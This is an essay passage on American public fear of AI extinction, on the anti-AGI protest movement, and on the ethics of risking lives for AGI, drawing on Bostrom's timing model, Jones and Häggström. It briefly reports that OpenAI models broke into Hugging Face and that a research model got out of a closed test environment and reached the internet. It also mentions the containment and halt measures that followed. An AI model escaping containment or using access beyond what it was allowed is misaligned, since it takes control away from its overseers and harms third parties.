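A list of answers can suggest concerns to people, so it also helps to know what they raise first in conversation. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for the Associated Press. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He only later mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody". He is only one person, but his order of priorities matches the polls.

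### Parents, women and the young

If fear for one's children drove opposition to AI, parents should be more opposed than other people. The pollsters' main reports don't compare parents with non-parents, but they do compare age groups, which gives some indirect evidence. In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Most Americans in their twenties have no children yet, while most of those over 65 have children and often grandchildren, so people evidently don't need to have a family to feel this fear. Young people may be more concerned because they have more of their own lives ahead of them, or because they are more familiar with the argument.

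Concern about the speed of AI shows no clear pattern by age. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found the opposite among registered voters in January, when over-65s were more likely than under-30s, and women more likely than men, to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. In YouGov (2026), younger adults were somewhat more likely to call the pace about right. Older people can be less afraid of extinction and still more annoyed by the speed, because a person can dislike how quickly AI is arriving without thinking that it will kill anyone.

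### Why the worried stay at home

The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters. If 27% of them think AI is likely to cause human extinction, that is about 46 million people. The July march in San Francisco, one of the larger American protests against AGI, drew hundreds (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*).

Most people who share the fear don't treat AI as a priority, which explains most of the gap between fear and action. According to The Argument, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not rank it among their two most important issues. Subtracting them from the 27% who thought AI was likely to end humanity leaves about 2% who also treated it as a priority. Some of the others may never have thought about the question before the pollster asked, and may have forgotten it afterwards. But 2% of registered voters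 is still more than three million people, so something else must be stopping most of them from acting.

The same is true of nuclear war. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 survey of 1,128 Americans, 55% picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Very few of them campaign for disarmament.

People may also fail to act because the danger seems distant. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks it stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but Republicans were hurt only after the Supreme Court did it. The magazine's poll gives him some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common.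 If he is right, opponents of AGI have a problem that abortion campaigners did not, because voters cannot respond to extinction after it happens. A smaller disaster might persuade people to act in time, but the Hugging Face break-in was perhaps too small and too technical to do so.

Theusch said he felt helpless: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters can hardly express the fear at the polls either, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. This sense of helplessness might explain why people who are afraid don't look for a protest, but it explains less well why so few join one that passes their own office.

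Trust that experts have the matter under control is a poor explanation for why so few people act on their fear. 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 67% disapproved of how the president was handling AI. Some people may trust scientists more than executives, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists on the subject, are among those warning of the danger.

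An economist would explain the low turnout by **free-riding**. A ban that saves everyone also saves the people who didn't protest, so each person has a reason to leave protesting to others. Suppose that one extra protester lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If a mother counted only her own life and those of her two children, her protest would save three billionths of a life on average. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million, so protesting would be worth about three cents to her, less than the bus fare. If she counted all eight billion people, it would save eight lives on average. Fear for their own family can therefore make people want a ban very much while giving them almost no selfish reason to protest for it. This may be why so many organisers come from effective altruism, whose members are used to counting strangers' lives. Guido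 Reichstadter, who left his teenage children in order to protect them, clearly doesn't calculate this way.

Free-riding alone can't explain why so few people act, because other causes have drawn mass protests despite it. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons, out of much the same fear for themselves and their children. They had a simple demand, a freeze, and churches and unions that could bus people in. The climate movement is as mixed as the opposition to AI, but an interviewee in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* argues that its factions all want less warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence have no such common aim.

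Finally, **the movement itself is reluctant** to take drastic measures. Pho examined this reluctance in December 2026. Morgan traces it to the movement's history of working with companies, think tanks and officials, and to its worry about not being taken seriously. An activist named Stewart once asked online why nobody was taking direct action to pause AI, and was surprised by how unpopular the idea of picketing OpenAI was on LessWrong. He addressed the objection that pressure might work only on the more responsible governments, which would pause and leave AI to worse ones. In reply, he asked whether his critics would support a worldwide movement that pressed governments to agree on a joint moratorium.

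The reluctance probably explains why the few thousand people who know the argument best have staged so few blockades. It explains little about why so few of the three million voters act, since most of them have presumably never heard of LessWrong. They might go to a march if a union or a church invited them, but until 2026 hardly anyone invited them.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

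Timnit Gebru and other critics of the 2023 pause letter thought that talk of a distant catastrophe distracted from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants read news headlines about AI, some describing it as a catastrophic risk, some describing its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and some describing its benefits. They then answered questions about their concerns.

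Participants who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it, and no less worried about present harms. All groups were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't fully answer the critics' objection, because newspapers have limited space and Senate committees have limited time. A legislator who holds a hearing on superintelligence may not hold one on biased hiring software, however worried voters are about both.

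The experiment also shows that a few headlines can raise the fear. Whether they would also raise support for a pause is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from pollsters testing different wordings. In spring 2023, YouGov described the proposed six-month pause in three ways. One version included a short case against the pause, and 60% still supported it while 21% opposed it. In another survey, a more neutral wording reduced support to 51%, with 25% opposed. The wording made some difference, but supporters outnumbered opponents by a wide margin in every version, so campaigners need a way to make people care about a pause more than they need a better argument for it.

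### What protest does to opinion

Researchers have studied protest for other causes much more than for this one. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to isolate the effect of turnout at the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away from some rallies but had nothing to do with local politics. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger and Republicans later won more votes in the 2010 elections. Turnout itself seems to have mattered, apparently because people who came then recruited others.

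Disruptive protest is riskier. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes experiments in which participants were shown accounts of protests that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking traffic or damaging property. It reports that the extreme protests reduced support for the movement because people found it harder to identify with the protesters. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract the most publicity.

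A radical group can nevertheless help more moderate groups in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had people read about a movement with two factions. When one faction used radical tactics, participants gave more support to the other, which looked reasonable by comparison. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. This is only a correlation, and people who follow the news more closely may differ in other ways.

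If the results carry over, Stop AI would have lost some sympathy by putting a chain on OpenAI's door, and PauseAI would have gained some. But the results may not carry over well, because the effect depends on the public being able to tell the two groups apart, and few people have heard of either. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, journalists questioned the head of PauseAI US about it, even though her group had expelled people merely for wanting to break the law.

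These experiments also measure approval, which opponents of AGI already have. Opponents could gain more from a protest that irritated some people but moved AI from a voter's tenth concern to the second than from a polite one that nobody noticed. None of the studies tested that trade-off.

### Protests and the companies' own pauses

Two of the biggest halts in AI development so far had no obvious connection to protesters. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company changed before resuming. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing the containment,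 and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI had recently had to admit that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave it a much stronger reason for the first of these than the student occupation of its Washington office eight days earlier. A campaigner could still claim credit based on the dates alone. The September pause had a known internal cause and ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs, whereas the protesters wanted work to stop until somebody outside the company was satisfied. Anthropic likewise made its own decision, on its own terms, to delay its next training run, although a man was on hunger strike outside when it announced the delay on 30 November.

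The changes companies made after protests were smaller. Google refused in April to name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then named them after PauseAI's demonstration and a letter from 60 British lawmakers. This is the clearest case of a company giving protesters something they had asked for, though it gave them only information. Anthropic promised a conditional pause in June 2026, three months after marchers outside its office had demanded one. The march may have helped, but the promise didn't require the company to do anything until others joined. Meta kept releasing model weights after the protest against it.

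Protesters may have had more influence through the companies' employees, since a company can ignore a protester more easily than an engineer it would struggle to replace. Dario Amodei reportedly urged his staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that some were listening. Employees also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. But most of them had probably read the same warnings as the protesters, often years before, so it is hard to tell how much the protests added.

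OpenAI's pauses do give the protesters one answer to companies' usual claim that they cannot stop while their rivals carry on. OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days without waiting for anyone, and it still released a new leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

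## Whether fear for oneself and one's children is a good reason to stop

People who oppose AGI because they want to live, and want their children to live, assume that these wishes are a reason to stop. Some philosophers and economists have calculated that self-interest can instead favour building AGI despite the risk. Everyone alive now will otherwise die of something, but a superintelligence that people could control might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so a person who refuses the risk may also be giving up a much longer life. Ben Goertzel's remark about his grandmother was a joking version of this argument.

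### Expected years of life

Suppose a person expects to live another L years without AGI. If somebody builds it, the person either dies at once, with probability p, or lives another L′ years. Building AGI raises the person's expected years if (1 − p) × L′ is greater than L, which is the same as:

p < 1 − L/L′

| Person | Years left without AGI | Years left if AGI goes well | Building it adds expected years if the risk is below |
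|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Adult | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Child | 75 | 90 | 17% |
| Child | 75 | 1,400 | 95% |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how long people would live with AGI. The two adult cases come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Forty years is roughly what the average person alive today has left, and 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they kept a healthy 20-year-old's yearly chance of dying.

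A child has more years to lose than an adult, so a modest gain justifies less risk for the child. This is a reason for parents to fear more for their children than for themselves, but the difference in justified risk almost disappears if AGI would let everyone live for centuries.

A small gain in life expectancy can outweigh a risk of death that sounds intolerable. At a risk of 10%, the lower bound of Evan Hubinger's estimate, AGI would have to add only about four and a half years to the adult's life expectancy, or a little over eight to the child's, for their expected years of life to be the same with or without it. Opponents who find a 10% risk obviously unacceptable therefore need an argument that relies on more than expected years of life.

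They can first point out that people don't value all years equally. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling the rest of their life and dying tonight, although it leaves their expected years unchanged. Economists allow for this by letting the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. With a typical estimate from health economics, the adult's thresholds fall from 33% to 26% and from 97% to 93%. Impatience makes a much bigger difference. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the thresholds fall to 15% and 44%, because most of the extra centuries are so far off that they have almost no value to them now.

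The benefits are also doubtful. AGI might kill no one and still fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the cure for people who can pay. Suppose someone who survives has only a one in a hundred chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lives as long as they would have without AGI. The threshold is then 25% for an adult and 15% for a child.

Finally, the formula compares building AGI today with never building it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which is the hardest demand to justify by self-interest. PauseAI wants a delay until researchers can guarantee safety, and a delay is much easier to defend if the risk falls in the meantime.

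### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* led PauseAI's founder to worry about AI, so Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many readers. Stuart Russell had compared AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since about 170,000 people already die every day. A patient who puts off the operation in the hope of a better surgeon could die while waiting.

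He works out the best time to operate from four quantities:

- m₀, a person's yearly chance of dying before AGI, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%;
- m₁, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%;
- p₀, the chance that AGI would kill everyone if somebody launched it today;
- r, the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.

If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected years are:

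E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. Expected years are highest when:

t = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Under the model, if AGI starts with a 20% risk of killing everyone and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year, the best wait before launch is eight months. At the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there should be no wait if it starts at 5%. A negative result for the wait means that people should launch immediately. With no safety progress, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk.

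Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to increase sharply once researchers have a system capable of AGI to examine, so a month's delay then would improve safety more than a month's delay now. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work cuts it by 10% a year until the system exists. The best policy is to pause for 1.3 years before the launch. If the planner can also speed up the earlier research, the best policy is to hurry and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 11 months sooner than it would have with no hurry and no pause.

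This advice assumes that the system is harmless while researchers examine it, because in the model AGI can kill people only when it is launched. Opponents of recursive self-improvement (RSI) expect humans to lose control during development. A small example is that OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment during a test. If the danger begins in the laboratory, hurrying to build the system to study it also makes the danger arrive sooner.

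Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It may also drive the work into secret or military programmes, or let chips and methods improve in the meantime, so that progress is explosive when it resumes. He says his paper does not by itself support any policy and asks readers not to dwell on the exact numbers.

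### What a year of waiting costs

The short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which he chose because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, deaths are concentrated in old age. By his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Using that rate in his formula raises the best wait from eight months to about ten years, even after a rough allowance for the ageing of people now alive.

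If AGI would prevent every death in the world, delaying it by a year means that 62 million people die who would otherwise have lived. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 82 million people on average. A year's delay therefore saves more of the people now alive than die because of it if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

How much someone loses by waiting also depends greatly on their age. Bostrom's model implies that a person should want to keep waiting while the extinction risk is above (m − m₁)/(m + r), where m is their yearly chance of dying now, m₁ is that chance after AGI arrives safely, and r is the fraction of the extinction risk that safety work removes each year. The table uses rounded American death rates and assumes that r is a tenth.

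| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Extinction risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | Waiting pays at any risk |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 70 | 2% | 15% |
| 85 | 9% | 46% |

A healthy ten-year-old is already less likely to die this year than Bostrom's rejuvenated adults would be, so the child loses no expected years by waiting. Once his model uses realistic death rates, it supports a delay both for parents who want one for their children's sake and for a 40-year-old with no children who simply wants to live.

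The result supports campaigners less if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer. If it were twice as good and the child discounted the future at 3% a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile once the risk fell to about 11%. The result also requires the delay to make AGI safer. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, people now alive should, taken together, stop waiting once the risk fell to about 39%. Someone who campaigns for a pause on grounds of self-interest therefore has to explain how researchers would use the time to reduce the risk.

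### Jones on wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. He imagines an AI that each year makes people 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good.

If c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) the value of a year of life at that level, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, society should stop when:

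u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is about six in the United States. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years. Survivors would then be about 55 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died. If extra consumption loses its appeal twice as fast, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 96% chance of survival. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side would be five, which is already less than six, so society should never switch the AI on.

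Bostrom notes that in Jones's work, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. Rich people gain little from more money, but they still want to live longer. A parent can therefore dismiss promises of wealth fairly easily, but promises of medical progress deserve a proper answer.

Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include growth that does not come from AI and the option of pausing for safety work. The original code contained an error. In a corrected version from August 2025, pausing is the best option in some cases.

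In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the official value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) on reducing AI's existential risk would be justified, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

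Jones's result is probably the most useful here for a frightened parent talking to a politician, because it uses the value the government itself places on a life and doesn't depend on a theory about the distant future. It supports spending on safety more directly than it supports a ban, though a government could also give up some growth for safety during a pause, much as it did during Covid.

### What Bostrom left out

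Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, found the paper abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom considers how long and how well people live but hardly considers what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to support this, and people accept some risk of death for much smaller rewards whenever they drive to a restaurant. But they can also reasonably treat the end of the world as worse than their own death.

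Jan Kulveit made a similar objection when LessWrong readers discussed Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours delay while concern for one's parents favours speed, and his paper suggests that the two roughly cancel out.

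They probably don't cancel out. At a risk of 20%, the 70-year-old in the table would still gain by waiting, so a typical grandmother and her grandchild would both want a delay. The conflict is with people who are very old or already seriously ill. Their claim is strong, but there are far fewer of them, and they may be especially unwilling to endanger their own children and grandchildren.

Other readers objected that superintelligence is not the only hope of a longer life, because narrower AI might help researchers slow ageing without the dangers of a system that can do everything. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In his five-year scenario with a 50% risk, cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to about six. PauseAI's plan to exempt narrow medical systems from its pause is therefore consistent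 with his calculation.

One reader feared outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled an obedient superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in servitude for centuries, with life-extending medicine prolonging the suffering. In Bostrom's formulas, death is the worst result of a failed launch. Any serious chance of something worse would lower the risk that a self-interested person should accept, and parents have an extra reason to fear it because their children would live with it longest.

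Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse his paper's perspective as correct all things considered. He wanted to work out what follows from one part of ethics before combining it with others. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for advice that the head of an AI company might follow. The paper's title and introduction state its limits clearly, but in his conclusions Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count.

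### Grandchildren who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Children who are already born count as much as anyone. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about his daughter losing a tooth, the fear was that she would not live to grow up, and her death would count fully as a harm on this view.

If AGI killed everyone before his daughter's own children were conceived, however, those children would never exist, and their never existing would not be worse for anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this position in the 1970s by arguing that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about whether to create additional happy people.

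Grandchildren born after AGI went ahead would also have no complaint, because without AGI different people would have been born. Which sperm meets which egg depends on the moment of conception, so a policy that changes people's jobs and where they live soon changes who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses it to argue for building AGI. He thinks we cannot meaningfully ask the people of a future without AGI what they would have preferred, because almost any change would replace them with different people. He would therefore consult only people alive now, and he believes they would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

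Decker draws this conclusion too quickly, because people alive now care about descendants who don't exist yet. A 20-year-old woman who hopes to have children loses something if she dies before having them, and so do her parents if they were looking forward to grandchildren. Michaël Trazzi was talking about this loss when he said that young people could not plan on having kids. On the person-affecting view, all of this can count as a loss to the living, but the lives the grandchildren would have had cannot count as an additional loss.

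Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks this makes the view a terrible guide for governments. He says nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but lived happily until they died. He also points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on very small chances of immortality.

A defender of the view replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The defender also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked the question in its plainest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

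Both of them may be right, because even a small concern for the future can change the answer. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months from now to 11 years from now. The risk at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%, and people can still expect to live about a thousand years.

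Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that purely selfish people should accept bigger gambles on AGI than people who care about humanity as a whole. A selfish person has only a few decades of life to lose, whereas humanity might otherwise last for a very long time. Protesters would therefore have a weaker case if they cared only about themselves.

People can also give future generations too much weight. Some philosophers value them so highly that preventing extinction would justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot use this reasoning and don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people now alive already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

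Another difficulty with delaying for the children's sake is that every decade will have healthy ten-year-olds with nothing to gain from haste. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end, because the people in charge would usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Parents who argue for a delay should be able to say when it should end, for example when further safety work has almost stopped reducing the risk.

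### Nobody asked

Many opponents would object to gambling on AGI even if the odds were good. Guido Reichstadter wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, and pointing to an expected gain of 1,000 years of life would not answer that question.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that approaches an opening drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. They were given a choice, unlike the eight billion people whose lives AI companies may be risking.

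The obvious principle, that nobody may put anyone's life at risk without their permission, would forbid nearly everything if taken literally. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and a single objector could stop a power station. Häggström accepts this, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everybody a veto would make large projects impossible, but people who cannot opt out haven't given informed consent in the medical sense.

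Hansson has proposed a more workable test: a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving passes reasonably well, because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, and most people impose about as much risk as they bear. AGI does worse, because a few companies impose the risk on everyone, including a farmer in Kenya who imposes no comparable risk on them. The risk itself is fairly equal, since the companies' executives would die too if things went wrong, but they chose it, and their shareholders would collect much of the reward if things went well.

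Accepting small risks repeatedly can also add up to accepting a large one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for the benefits of AI. Häggström points out that if each new model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact). People would need to agree to a limit on the total risk, which no company currently tracks.

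Expected years also don't show how a risk is distributed among people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can be read as the share of humanity that dies. One reader noticed that the simplest formula then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the plan mass murder. Bostrom answered that the formula was not meant to show what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. His answer is sensible, but it means the calculation cannot settle whether anyone has the right to go ahead.

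His comparison with surgery has the same gap. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, or the parents' consent if the patient is a young child. Parents would be right to refuse a dangerous operation on a healthy ten-year-old, even if the surgeon promised remarkable results and another patient urgently needed the same operation. AGI can't be developed for dying people without exposing everyone else to the risk, including healthy children.

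People dying of diseases that AGI might cure can reply that nobody asked for their consent either. A woman with cancer, for example, could die five years before a cure would have arrived because of a government ban on AGI that she never agreed to. One LessWrong reader stressed that a pause would harm billions of people now alive, including the readers' own parents.

One answer is that cancer would kill the patient, whereas an AGI company would kill Reichstadter's children. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save. This distinction supports a company's own decision not to build AGI more than it supports a government ban. A ban stops somebody who is trying to save the patient, and officials who blocked a safe cure for no reason would bear much of the blame for her death.

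A better answer is that her right to be rescued doesn't include a right to endanger everyone else. She may take an experimental drug that could kill her, but she may not have it put in the town's water supply, even if that is the only way she can get it and it might benefit the other residents too. Her claim gets stronger as the risk to the others gets smaller, and at some point it would be selfish of them to refuse, but a 10% risk is far too high for that.

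The people made safer by a ban would owe something to patients waiting for cures that AGI might bring. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if we forbid someone a risky activity to protect ourselves, we should compensate that person for the disadvantage, as with a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. By this argument, supporters of a ban on AGI should pay for much more medical research and keep narrow medical AI legal, which would also reduce the number of people who die while waiting.

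Both building AGI and waiting expose people to deaths they did not choose, so individual consent cannot decide between them. Häggström suggests that companies should at least need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Similarly, the 2025 statement on superintelligence made public buy-in a condition of lifting its ban. Decker thinks people would accept the gamble and Häggström thinks they would refuse it, but neither has asked them. The Quinnipiac poll, in which most Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop, is some evidence against Decker, though the pollsters didn't ask about a gamble that could bring 1,400 years of life.

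About two billion of the people at risk are under 15 and could not vote, so their parents would have to consider their interests when voting. A father who was outvoted would still have to live with a risk to his children that he had refused. But he would have had a say, which is as much as citizens get before a war.
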